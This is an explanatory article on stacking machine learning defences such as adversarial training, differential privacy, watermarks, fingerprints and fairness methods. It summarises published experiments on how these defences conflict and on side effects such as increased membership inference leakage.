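# Evaluating combinations of machine learning defences

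## The defences, where they act and how each is scored

A machine learning defence is a technique that reduces one risk to a model, such as theft, leaks of private training data, or inputs altered to cause errors. Researchers have mostly designed and tested defences one at a time, but the owner of a working model often needs several at once. Two or more defences on the same model are called a stack.

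In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) trained a small classifier on 11,852 images from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, to predict whether a person is under 30. It was right for about 80% of the faces in the test set. Suppose a company sells age checks based on such a model. A teenager could add faint noise to a photograph and pass for 35. Whoever supplied the training images could have planted a trigger, such as a white square, that flips the answer. People may not want anyone to learn that their photographs were used for training. A competitor could send the model thousands of queries and train a copy on the answers. The error rate may also differ between men and women. Published defences exist for each of these problems and work to some degree on their own, but the company also needs to know what to expect when it uses them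 all together.

### Where a defence acts

Two defences can interfere with each other only through something they both affect: the data, the model's weights, or the finished model's inputs or outputs. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a testbed for chaining defences together and sorts defences into four pipeline stages by their inputs and outputs. Before training, a defence takes a dataset and returns a dataset, perhaps with suspicious records removed. During training, it takes a dataset and a model architecture and produces a trained model. After training, it takes the trained model and some data and returns a modified model, for example with some weights removed. At deployment, it leaves the model unchanged and acts on users' inputs or the model's answers.

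Duddu and colleagues, who introduced Def\Con, a method for predicting conflicts between defences without running them, use three stages and include deployment in the period after training. They count fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen data, as a defence during training, while Sharma's group counts it as one after training. These differences change what a rule such as "defences at different stages do not clash" predicts. For example, pruning a model's weights and then explaining its answers involves one stage in Duddu's scheme but two in Sharma's.

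### Altered inputs and planted triggers

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model err. Adversarial training uses such inputs as training material. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

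Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and θ the model's weights. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. *S* is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, such as changing each pixel by at most a small amount. The inner maximum represents the attack, in which the attacker chooses the permitted change that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the weights to make that highest loss as low as possible.

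In practice the inner part is a short search. It starts from a random point inside the permitted set, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the image back into the set if it has left it, and repeats. Training then updates the weights on the altered image as if it were an ordinary one. The usual score is accuracy on attacked inputs, and higher is better. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

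Outlier and backdoor removal deals with bad training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images and gives them all the same chosen label. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A defender can remove training records that look unlike the rest, fine-tune the model on clean data, or prune the parts of the network that react differently to poisoned images. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of images with the trigger that still get the attacker's label, and lower is better. In their tests, Duddu and colleagues put a 5-by-5-pixel white patch on 10% of the training images.

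Sharma and colleagues use a second score for this family, the area under the ROC curve. For an outlier filter, this is the chance that it ranks a random bad record as more suspicious than a random good one. Higher is better here, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect sorting.

### Private training and the meaning of epsilon

In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. Differential privacy counters this by limiting how much any one record can change the result of training. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) described a training procedure that does this. It became the most common way to add differential privacy to neural networks and similar models, according to the practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023).

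Each step of the procedure picks a random group of records and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights affects the loss on that record most, and its length measures how strong that effect is. The procedure then clips the gradients by shrinking any that are longer than a limit *C* to length *C*. If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays the same. Next, the procedure adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, divides by the group size and uses the result to update the weights. It also tracks the total privacy loss over all the steps.

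Clipping each record's gradient before averaging limits how much any one record can shift the average, and noise on the same scale as that limit hides the influence that remains. This can weaken a watermark made of unusual training images. Ordinary training sometimes clips too, but usually after averaging, when an unusual record has already shifted the average. Calculating a separate gradient for each record is also the slowest part of the computation.

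The guarantee compares two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. *M* is the randomised training procedure and *O* is any set of possible outcomes:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

The small term δ allows for a rare failure of the bound, but the strength of the bound depends mainly on epsilon (ε), which is in an exponent. For example, if δ is ignored and a feature appears in 1% of the models trained without a certain person's photograph, an epsilon of 1 gives a factor of about 2.7, so the feature can appear in at most 2.7% of the models trained with the photograph. An attacker who sees the feature learns a little. At an epsilon of 50, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, which puts the limit far above 100%, so the bound rules out nothing.

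The studies of stacks use both kinds of value. Duddu and colleagues reached an epsilon of 2.89 on the face classifier, which gives a factor of about 18, while Sharma and colleagues set a target of 50. Both groups tested differentially private training, but only the first has a meaningful guarantee. The noise in the second case may still weaken real attacks, but this has to be measured. Sharma and colleagues run a membership inference attack, again scored by the area under the ROC curve. Here the curve describes the attacker's success, so lower is better.

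Epsilon also depends on how tight the proof is. For the same training setup (10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the data), Abadi and colleagues calculated an epsilon of 9.34 with the best general theorem then available and 1.26 with their own tighter accounting. The corresponding factors, e^epsilon, are about 11,000 and 3.5.

### Ownership, fairness and explanations

A model watermark is a behaviour that the owner puts into a model in order to recognise copies later. The simplest kind is a backdoor, which the owner creates by adding a patch to some training images and giving them a chosen label. If a suspect model gives that label to patched images, it probably descends from the owner's. Duddu and colleagues used the same white patch on the same 10% of images for both this watermark and the backdoor attack. The score is watermark accuracy, the share of patched images that get the chosen label,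 and higher is better. Another variant leaves the original model unchanged and falsifies 0.2% of the answers it gives to users. If someone trains a copy on those answers, the copy learns the watermark, so the test has to run on the copy.

Data watermarks resemble model watermarks, but they mark a dataset so that its owner can tell whether someone trained on it without permission. If a stranger trains a new model from scratch on the marked data, a data watermark should flag it, but a model watermark should not, because the new model is independent work. The test in Duddu and colleagues' paper compares the model's confidence on 100 marked images with its confidence on 100 plain ones, and the score is the rate of successful detection.

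The word watermark has a third common use, for signals in generated text or pictures that help people recognise machine-made content. The watermarks here instead identify a model or a dataset, even when the model's outputs contain the mark, as with the falsified answers.

Fingerprints serve the same purpose as model watermarks without changing the model. Both groups use dataset inference, which relies on a model behaving slightly differently on the records it was trained on than on other records. If a suspect model shows the same difference on the owner's training data, it probably derives from the owner's model. Duddu and colleagues report a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing a resemblance this strong in an unrelated model, and accept ownership below 0.05. Sharma and colleagues list a confidence score for fingerprints instead, for which higher values are stronger evidence of ownership.

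Group fairness methods reduce differences in how a model treats groups such as men and women. One approach adds a penalty for such differences to the training objective. Duddu and colleagues score the result by the equalised-odds gap, which is the difference between the sexes in how often people of the same true age class get a given answer, and is ideally zero. Sharma and colleagues use demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets the positive answer, regardless of the true class. The two measures can disagree. If the women in the test set are younger than the men, a perfect age classifier has no equalised-odds gap but fails demographic parity.

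Explanations show which parts of an input drove a prediction. Researchers list them among the defences because they can reveal discrimination, although they don't stop any attack. Duddu and colleagues score explanations by their error and count a lower error as better. Sharma and colleagues also report an "explanation error", but mark higher values as better. They describe it as a measure of how accurately the explanation reflects the model's behaviour, which fits that direction better than it fits the name.

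### One model, one defence at a time

A defence's single-defence baseline is its score when applied alone. Duddu and colleagues measured this baseline for each defence on the face classifier, averaging over five runs, and the table gives most of their results. Without any defence, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary faces was 80.3%.

| Defence | Score | Better when | No defence | Defence alone | Accuracy on ordinary faces |
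|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Accuracy on attacked faces | higher | 0% | 37.4% | 73.4% |
| Backdoor removal by fine-tuning | Attack success rate | lower | 100% | 56.6% | 79.0% |
| Backdoor removal by pruning | Attack success rate | lower | 100% | 8.6% | 65.4% |
| Differentially private training | Epsilon | lower | infinite | 2.89 | 74.1% |
| Model watermark in the training data | Watermark accuracy | higher | 0% | 100% | 79.8% |
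| Fingerprint | p-value | lower | not applicable | below 0.05 | unchanged |
| Group fairness penalty | Equalised-odds gap, in points | lower | 28.1 | 10.9 | 76.9% |
| Explanations | Explanation error | lower | not applicable | 0.59 | unchanged |

Defences said to "work alone" differ widely in how well they do so. Adversarial training raises accuracy on attacked faces from zero to 37%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. Pruning nearly removes the backdoor but lowers ordinary accuracy by 15 points. Fine-tuning barely lowers accuracy, but its result varied across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 38 points. If combining fine-tuning with another defence changed this last score by ten points, that would be very weak evidence of an effect, because repeating fine-tuning alone could easily change it as much.

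### Proved limits and measured ones

Most scores in the table measure the result of one particular attack or test. Epsilon is instead a proved limit that holds even against an attacker who knows the training procedure, has the model's weights and controls all the other training records.

A proof can understate a defence's protection, as the drop from 9.34 to 1.26 showed, while a measurement tends to overstate it because a stronger attack may exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and never found a much worse input, but they conceded that isolated worse inputs could exist. Duddu and colleagues warn that a badly tuned attack can make a defence look effective, so they ran several versions of AutoAttack, a suite of attacks on classifiers, and reported the lowest resulting accuracy.

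Proofs also exist for some of the other risks. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan note in *SoK* (2023), an earlier survey of defences and risks, that certified methods put an upper limit on the loss that altered inputs or poisoned records can cause. The plain adversarial training in the table has no such guarantee.

When defences are combined, a measured score applies only to the exact model tested, so the test has to be rerun after any change to that model. But a proved epsilon can survive some changes. Later changes to a privately trained model cannot weaken the guarantee if they use only the model, so Duddu and colleagues treat defences applied after private training as adding no privacy loss. This condition is easy to break, for example by fine-tuning on a sample of the original training photographs. That uses the private records again, so the privacy accounting has to include the fine-tuning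 step.

### Why a stack has no total score

Sharma and colleagues record each stack's result as a vector containing accuracy on ordinary test data, followed by one score for each property they measure. The vector does not include a rule for combining these numbers into a total. Here are two invented stacks for the face classifier.

| Score | Better when | Stack A | Stack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary faces | higher | 77% | 72% |
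| Accuracy on attacked faces | higher | 25% | 38% |
| Watermark accuracy | higher | 98% | 60% |
| Epsilon | lower | 8 | 3 |
| Equalised-odds gap, in points | lower | 14 | 20 |

Stack A does better on three scores and stack B on two. That count means little, since adding the success of membership inference as a second privacy score would probably favour B and tie the count. Averaging has a similar problem, because the privacy row could just as well show e^ε instead of epsilon, and its entries would then be about 3,000 and 20, enough to outweigh the percentages in the table. Any total needs weights that depend on the owner's priorities. A company that mainly fears copying would choose A, and a hospital with patients' faces in its training set would probably choose B. An outsider can rank the two without knowing the owner's priorities only if one stack does at least as well on every score and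 better on at least one.

Studies of stacks mostly avoid the problem by comparing each defence's score in the stack with its score alone. Two defences conflict if at least one works clearly worse in the stack than it does alone. They align (in a sense unrelated to AI alignment) if each works at least about as well as it does alone. Duddu and colleagues also compare each score with that of the undefended model. A watermark that falls from 100% to 60%, for example, is much weaker but still better than no watermark. If a defence in a stack scores below the undefended model, the owner is more exposed to the risk it was meant to reduce than they would be with no defence.

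## Model watermarks under adversarial and private training

A watermarked model can lose most of its watermark if it is also trained privately. With adversarial training, the watermark can instead reduce the model's protection against altered inputs. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, measured both effects on small image classifiers. They trained over 1,000 models, repeating each single defence five times and each pair ten times.

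### Data, models and ownership checks

The experiments used three public image datasets with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (colour pictures of animals and vehicles). A four-layer network classified the MNIST and FashionMNIST images, and ResNet20, a 20-layer network, classified the CIFAR10 images. Private training used an epsilon of 3, which gives a factor of about 20. Adversarial training covered perturbations of up to 0.25 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and up to 10/255 (about 0.04) for CIFAR10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

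The watermark was a backdoor triggered by whole images rather than by a patch like the one on the face classifier. For each classifier, Szyller and Asokan took 100 images from an unrelated dataset, gave them random labels, and trained the model to predict those labels. They used pictures of clothing for the digit classifier, digits for the clothing classifier, and traffic signs for the CIFAR10 classifier. To check a suspect model, the owner runs it on the trigger images and counts how often it gives the assigned labels.

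The study also tested radioactive data, a data watermark. The owner adds faint perturbations to some of the training images, here 10%, using a search much like the one that finds adversarial examples. A model trained on the marked images should have a lower loss on them than on the unmarked versions, and the score measures this difference. A third check, the dataset inference fingerprint, passed in every combination.

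A combination counted as a conflict if watermark accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points, or if accuracy on ordinary or attacked images fell by more than 10. Radioactive data failed if its score dropped below 0.01. Szyller and Asokan stress that acceptable losses depend on the application, so another owner could choose different thresholds.

| Score | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
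| Watermark accuracy, watermark alone | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Watermark accuracy with private training | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| Watermark accuracy with adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Accuracy on attacked images, adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| Accuracy on attacked images with the watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| Accuracy on attacked images with radioactive data | 95% | 69% | 81% |
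| Radioactive data score, alone | 0.284 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
| Radioactive data score with private training | 0.091 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Radioactive data score with adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

### Why private training weakens the watermark

The watermark relies on memorisation. Nothing in 50,000 pictures of animals and vehicles helps a network predict that one particular stop sign should be labelled "frog", so it has to learn that label as an isolated fact. In ordinary training, the network gets the stop sign wrong, which produces a high loss and a large gradient. Few other records push the weights in the same direction, but the size of the gradient makes up for this, and the network learns the label after many passes through the data.

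Private training clips the stop sign's gradient. Suppose that gradient has length 20, a typical truck's has length 0.5, and the clipping limit is 1, as it was in these experiments. Clipping shrinks the stop sign's gradient to a twentieth of its length and leaves the truck's unchanged. The gradients from thousands of trucks point in similar directions, so their sum is large compared with the noise that private training adds, but the stop sign's single clipped gradient is not. The network therefore still learns to recognise trucks but mostly fails to learn the stop sign.

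Better tuning of the noise can't fully remove this problem, because the watermark works only if the model's answers reveal that the trigger images were in the training data. Differential privacy limits how much those answers can reveal about any record.

### How many matches prove ownership

Szyller and Asokan describe the watermark as destroyed on all three datasets. Whether it still proves anything depends on how often an unrelated model would match the labels by accident. If the owner drew the labels at random from *m* classes, an unrelated model matches each one with probability 1/*m*, whatever answers it tends to give. The chance of at least *k* matches on *n* trigger images is then

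$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ matches})=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-j}$$

With 100 trigger images and ten classes, an unrelated model matches about 10 of the trigger labels on average. It matches 15 or more about 7% of the time, so a watermark reduced to 15 matches is weak evidence of ownership. An owner who tested 20 unrelated models against that threshold would expect one or two false alarms. The 12 matches left on CIFAR10 are even weaker evidence, since an unrelated model does at least that well about 30% of the time.

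On the other two datasets, private training lowered both watermark scores by more than 60 points, a clear conflict, but the remaining matches would still identify the model. An unrelated model reaches 30 matches about once in 40 million tries, and 36 about three times in a trillion. The CIFAR10 watermark did disappear, but the privately trained model classified only 38% of ordinary images correctly, against 92% with no defence, so few owners would want to deploy it.

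These calculations apply to the owner's model, before a thief has changed it. Fine-tuning or pruning a stolen copy can remove further matches, and a watermark that starts at 30 has a much smaller margin than one that starts at 99.

The calculation also assumes that the claimant fixed the labels in advance. Otherwise anyone could show a model 100 unusual pictures, write down its answers and present them as a watermark. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) prevented this in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* with a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record of the trigger images and labels that the owner can open later but cannot alter. A false claimant then has to guess the labels before seeing the model's answers.

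The minimum accuracy for verifying a watermark should depend on the number of classes as well as the number of images. An unrelated two-class age classifier would match about 50 of 100 random labels on average, and 58 or more about 7% of the time. It would therefore reach a fixed threshold of 50% about half the time, although the same threshold would be very strict for ten classes. *WAFFLE* (2020), which describes a watermark for models that several parties train together, calculates its minimum watermark accuracy from both numbers.

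### Why radioactive data survived private training

Private training also weakened radioactive data. Its score fell by about two thirds on MNIST but hardly at all on CIFAR10, and it stayed well above 0.01 on every dataset. Szyller and Asokan attribute this to the perturbations pushing many images in the same few directions, so that their gradients add up even after clipping, much like those of the trucks. Duddu and colleagues add that the marked images are ordinary training pictures with correct labels and a faint change, rather than outliers, so clipping removes little from their gradients.

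The number of marked images may also have helped. Ten per cent of a 50,000-image training set is 5,000 images, fifty times the size of the trigger set. When Szyller and Asokan varied the number of trigger images in the backdoor watermark, larger sets survived private training better. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the kind of mark and how much from the number of marked images.

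### Adversarial training and the backdoor watermark

Szyller and Asokan expected adversarial training to harm the backdoor watermark too, because it also makes individual records harder for a network to fit. The watermark was almost unaffected, at 97% to 99%. Combining the two instead weakened adversarial training, lowering accuracy on attacked images by 17 points on CIFAR10 and 18 on FashionMNIST. The CIFAR10 result is more reliable, with a standard deviation of one point over ten runs, compared with 11 for FashionMNIST.

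Later papers by Duddu and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues misreport this result, citing the experiment as evidence that adversarial training suppresses the watermark. The two defences do conflict, but the loss is in robustness. An owner who relied on these papers would test the watermark, find it intact, and wrongly conclude that the defences work together.

The watermark probably survives because adversarial training does not limit the influence of a single record. It replaces the stop sign with a slightly altered one that is just as unusual and has the same label, so the network can still memorise it. Szyller and Asokan conjecture that the memorised images then damage robustness because, inside the network, they lie closer to the ordinary training images than their appearance suggests. Each one creates a small region with a random label, and an attacker can push an ordinary image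 into that region with a small change. They did not test this explanation directly.

Ordinary accuracy on FashionMNIST also fell, from 87% with adversarial training alone to 80% with the watermark added. The statistical test could not confirm that the loss stayed within 10 points on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. Szyller and Asokan then raised the limit to 11 points, which the test did confirm, and declared no conflict in ordinary accuracy. Changing a limit after seeing the results is weak practice, but the two defences conflict either way because of the loss of robustness.

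Another group also found, in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023), that a watermark can survive adversarial training but become easier to remove. Watermark accuracy was above 98% with or without adversarial training. Fine-tuning then reduced it to 57% in the ordinary model and 21% in the adversarially trained one. Across six removal attacks, the adversarially trained model kept less of its watermark than the ordinary model in four and more in two. Adversarial training makes a model's answers stable when the input changes slightly, but removal attacks change the weights, so there is no general reason to expect adversarial training to protect the watermark. The paper does not establish why the watermark became more fragile.

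### Adversarial training and radioactive data

Radioactive data fared much worse, with scores close to zero on all three datasets. The owner detects the mark by looking for a difference in loss between marked and plain versions of the same picture. Adversarial training removes this difference because it replaces every training image, marked or not, with a heavily perturbed variant, which teaches the network to treat small variants of a picture alike. Robustness did not suffer, so whoever trains the model has no reason to notice a problem.

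This matters most when different parties own the data and the model. A vendor might sell marked face images to a company that uses adversarial training only to protect its age checks. If the company later passes the images on and the next buyer also trains adversarially, the vendor can no longer trace them. Szyller and Asokan advise vendors to tell customers in advance which training methods their marks can't withstand. This helps with honest customers, but dishonest ones can also learn from the warning how to remove the mark.

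The summary in slides on the same experiments is that strong regularisers "patch weaknesses" that watermarks and radioactive data exploit. A regulariser is anything that stops a network from fitting its training records too closely. The summary fits private training with the trigger set and adversarial training with radioactive data, where one defence removes what the other relies on. It does not fit adversarial training with the trigger set, where the watermark stayed and robustness fell.

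### Looking for settings that serve both

The simplest fix to try is weakening one defence slightly to see whether the other recovers. Szyller and Asokan tried this for each conflicting pair and found "no sweet spot".

Under private training, watermark accuracy stayed below 50% at all three values of epsilon tested. The researchers considered even increasing epsilon from 3 to 4.5 too permissive, since it would raise the factor e^epsilon in the privacy guarantee from about 20 to about 90. Larger trigger sets helped somewhat, but watermarking and private training still conflicted on all three datasets.

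Reducing the permitted perturbation from 0.25 to 0.1 ended the conflict between the watermark and adversarial training on FashionMNIST, but the resulting model resists only much smaller changes to its inputs. On CIFAR10 the conflict remained even with a smaller perturbation. Using 25 trigger images instead of 100 improved robustness, but not enough to end the conflict on either dataset. With fewer triggers, the chance of an accidental match on CIFAR10 rose from about 10⁻⁹² to 10⁻¹⁸, so a match is still far stronger evidence than any ownership dispute would need.

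Under adversarial training, the score for radioactive data stayed near zero even when the marked share of the training set rose from 10% to 20% and then 35%. These increases also lowered ordinary accuracy.

### Training the watermark separately

For the other repair, Szyller and Asokan applied private or adversarial training only to the main data. They trained the model separately on the trigger images used to check ownership, without clipping, noise or perturbations.

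| Pair and score | Dataset | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training: watermark accuracy | MNIST | 36% | 97% |
| | FashionMNIST | 30% | 99% |
| | CIFAR10 | 12% | 67% |
| Adversarial training: accuracy on attacked images | MNIST | 88% | 89% |
| | FashionMNIST | 51% | 51% |
| | CIFAR10 | 65% | 69% |

With private training, the repair restored the watermark completely on two datasets and largely on the third, CIFAR10, with 67 matches out of 100. Szyller and Asokan still count CIFAR10 as a conflict because 67% is well below 97%, but that many matches would be practically impossible by chance.

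Part of the repaired model's training had no clipping or noise, and they leave open whether the model is still private. Later changes can't weaken a privacy guarantee if they use only the model. Traffic signs from a public collection contain nothing about the private records, so a training step on them uses only the current model and public data. The guarantee for the private records should therefore still hold. The trigger images lose their guarantee, but they don't need one because they are already public. This reasoning fails if the owner makes triggers out of private records, as with the face classifier, where the trigger images are training photographs with a white patch added.

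With adversarial training, separate training barely changed robustness, and watermark accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 97% to 90%. Separate training also left radioactive data near zero. Its failure to restore robustness fits the explanation that the memorised triggers themselves reduce it. Private training harms the watermark through the way it processes gradients, so exempting the trigger images removes the cause, but adversarial training loses robustness because the network has learned 100 random labels, which happens however the owner trains them.

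### Watermarks from larger perturbations

If foreign images with random labels cause the problem, a different kind of trigger image might avoid it. Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (*Elevating Defenses*, 2023) made their watermarks from the training images instead. They first trained a model adversarially, then used it to create 100 adversarial examples with a larger perturbation than the training covered. On MNIST, training covered perturbations up to 0.25 and the watermarks used 0.4. On FashionMNIST, training covered perturbations up to 0.15 and the watermarks used 0.3. They then trained a new model on the training data and the watermarks.

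The perturbation should be small enough that the watermark images resemble the perturbed images already used in training, so that learning them doesn't disturb the model's other predictions. It must also be large enough to fall outside the range that adversarial training covers, or every adversarially trained model would classify the watermark images correctly and appear to carry the watermark. The larger size seems to meet this second condition, because the first model classified almost none of the images at that size correctly.

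| Accuracy on attacked images | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 92.8% | 71.0% |
| With a watermark of foreign images | 88.4% | 57.8% |
| With a watermark of larger perturbations | 92.0% | 65.8% |

The watermark made from foreign images already had 100% accuracy on both datasets, so it needed no improvement. Thakkar and colleagues recovered almost all of the lost robustness on MNIST and about three fifths of it on FashionMNIST, where watermark accuracy fell to 93%. They don't report how much the eight-point robustness gain on FashionMNIST varied between runs. In a similar experiment by Szyller and Asokan, robustness on that dataset had a standard deviation of 11 points, so the gain could partly be due to chance.

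The benefit was larger in stolen copies. Thakkar and colleagues trained copies on the watermarked model's answers, as a thief with only query access would. These copies gave the owner's label to 6% to 8% of the foreign images, but to 54% to 56% of the larger perturbations. The figure for the perturbations rose to 60% to 68% when the thief also knew the architecture and used adversarial training. The copies' ordinary accuracy was as low as 56%, so better copies might behave differently. A thief who obtained the FashionMNIST model itself could prune 90% of it and reduce the new watermark to about 30%, while the foreign images survived pruning better.

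It is less clear whether such a watermark can wrongly identify an independently trained model as stolen. Thakkar and colleagues cite an earlier objection by Namba and Sakuma that adversarial examples may make unmarked models look marked. They reply that adversarially trained models fail at larger perturbations. But they measured this failure on the same model that the images were designed to fool. An independently trained model may classify many of these images correctly, and the chance calculation for random labels doesn't apply to it. Stolen copies score 54% to 68% against a threshold of 50%, but assessing the risk of false accusations also requires the scores of independent models, which are missing. The experiments also cover only MNIST and FashionMNIST, not CIFAR10, where the original conflict was clearest.

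### Differences within a category

The effect of combining a watermark with adversarial training depends on the type of watermark. Foreign images with random labels survive but lower robustness. Larger perturbations also survive and lower robustness less, while the faint marks of radioactive data disappear without noticeably lowering it. Data watermarks also differ in how they work. Duddu and colleagues mark their datasets with a white patch that acts as a backdoor, so the survival of radioactive data under private training is not evidence that their mark would survive too.

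Szyller and Asokan also discuss ScatterDP, another private training method, which converts each image into a fixed set of features and privately trains only a small classifier on those features. It reaches higher accuracy than the procedure they tested, but they did not run it with a watermark, because they judged the classifier too small to memorise a trigger set, and a larger one would lose the benefit of the method. An owner who switched to ScatterDP to improve the poor accuracy on CIFAR10 would therefore probably still have no watermark.

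## When a defence changes a risk it was not built for

Training a face classifier to withstand altered photographs may make it easier to find out whose photographs are in the training set. A defence can reduce one risk and increase another even when no other defence is in use. *SoK*, a survey by Duddu and colleagues, calls this side effect an unintended interaction between a defence and a risk.

A tester finds a conflict by comparing a defence's score in a stack with its score alone. To find an unintended interaction, the tester takes an attack that the defence was not designed to stop and runs it on the model with and without the defence. A stack can have a harmful interaction even if it has no conflicts. Suppose the company adds a fingerprint to an adversarially trained model and both defences keep their scores. Neither score measures membership inference, so the company would not notice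 if that attack had become easier.

### How adversarial training exposes training data

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) reports membership inference attacks on models each trained with one of six defences against altered inputs. The simplest attack guesses that an image was in the training data if the model's confidence in its correct label is above a threshold, because models tend to be more confident about images they were trained on. A variant first perturbs the image to try to fool the model, then measures the remaining confidence in the correct label.

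The variant works because adversarial training makes the model stable around its training images, and much of that stability does not carry over to new images. On CIFAR10, the adversarially trained model classified 96% of attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. An image that keeps its label under attack is therefore more likely to come from the training set.

Half of the images in the test were from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the better of the two attacks for each model.

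| Dataset | Attack accuracy, ordinary training | Attack accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy on ordinary test images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 68.8% | 98.3%, 96.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 57.1% | 64.5% | 92.2%, 90.9% |
| CIFAR10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | 95.0%, 87.3% |

Song and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best for the attacker, but a real attacker would have to estimate it. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than two points on the two smaller problems, so an owner who checked only that measure would see little sign of the leak.

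Several variations support the proposed mechanism. When the researchers perturbed only half of the CIFAR10 training images, the attack was right 67% of the time instead of 76%. Reducing the permitted perturbation from 8/255 to 2/255 had the same effect. When they removed ten training images at a time and retrained, the model's confidence in the missing images changed more under adversarial training than under ordinary training, which means each image had more influence on the model.

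Three defences that train on a proven upper limit for the loss were an exception on FashionMNIST. The attack was right only 51% to 53% of the time against them, less often than against the undefended model. These models fitted even their training images poorly, which left the attacker little difference to exploit. Song and colleagues then tried one of these defences on a fifth of the CIFAR10 training data, a set small enough for the model to fit. Attack accuracy rose from 71.5% without the defence to as much as 78.5% with it.

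The side effect may be avoidable. Adding a penalty that keeps the model's outputs similar on attacked and ordinary images raised accuracy on attacked FashionMNIST test images from 68% to 79% and lowered the membership attack's success rate from 64% to 51%, almost the level of guessing. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by four points. On Yale Face, the same penalty only lowered the attack's success rate from 69% to 63%. Song and colleagues leave open whether every robust training method must leak more.

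### Measurements with a stronger attack

An attack can guess fairly accurately on average whether images were in the training set, yet be unable to identify any of them with confidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, showed this for a confidence attack on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR10 but with 100 classes. The attack was right 76% of the time, but when its threshold was strict enough that it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of images from outside the training set, it correctly flagged just 0.08% of the training images, which is no better than chance.

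They therefore switched to LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. The attacker trains many comparison models, half with a given image and half without it, and checks which half the target model's confidence resembles more. At the same false alarm rate, LiRA found 26% of the training images.

Tests with LiRA confirmed the earlier result. Adversarial training raised the share of training images found from 8.2% to 23.8% on CIFAR10 and from 34% to 69% on CIFAR-100. But the size of the leak depends on the training method. A variant called AWP, which perturbs the model's weights as well as the images, gave 10.6% on CIFAR10 with about the same ordinary accuracy. That figure had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so it is hard to distinguish from the 8.2% found without a defence.

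*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that LiRA's reported success is overstated. Well-regularised models leak much less, and accusations become less reliable when few of the candidates were in the training data. At the CIFAR10 rates, about 99% of accusations are correct with or without adversarial training if half the candidates are training images. If only one candidate in 100 is, 45% are correct against the ordinary model and 71% against the adversarially trained one. The defence still makes the leak worse, but when training images are this rare, many accusations against either model are wrong.

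### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

*SoK* proposes that most unintended interactions have two underlying causes. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record, and measures how much the model's success on that record depends on having trained on it:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\leftarrow A(S)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

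Here *S* is the training set, *A* is the training procedure and *f* is the resulting model. For the watermark's stop sign labelled "frog", the first probability is close to 1 and the second is about 0.1, so memorisation is about 0.9. For an ordinary picture of a truck, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so memorisation is close to zero.

Duddu and colleagues then list eight factors that affect one or both causes. Four concern the data: the size of the training set, the number of rare classes, the number of input attributes, and how much the model relies on stable features, which still predict the label when the data changes. Three concern the training objective: how smooth the loss is, how much the model's outputs differ between groups (such as training and new records, or men and women), and how far the training records lie from the decision boundary. The last factor is the model's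 capacity.

One guideline for predicting how a defence affects a risk starts from the factors they share. If the defence's effectiveness and the risk both rise or both fall with a factor, that factor predicts that the defence will increase the risk. If they move in opposite directions, it predicts a decrease. When the factors disagree, the researcher uses expert judgement to pick the dominant one, usually one from the training objective, because attacks exploit such factors directly. An experiment then checks whether other factors matter.

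Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors.

| Factor | Relation to adversarial training | Relation to membership inference | Predicted effect on the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | up | down | smaller |
| Number of rare classes | down | up | smaller |
| Reliance on stable features | up | down | smaller |
| Output difference between training and new records | up | up | larger |
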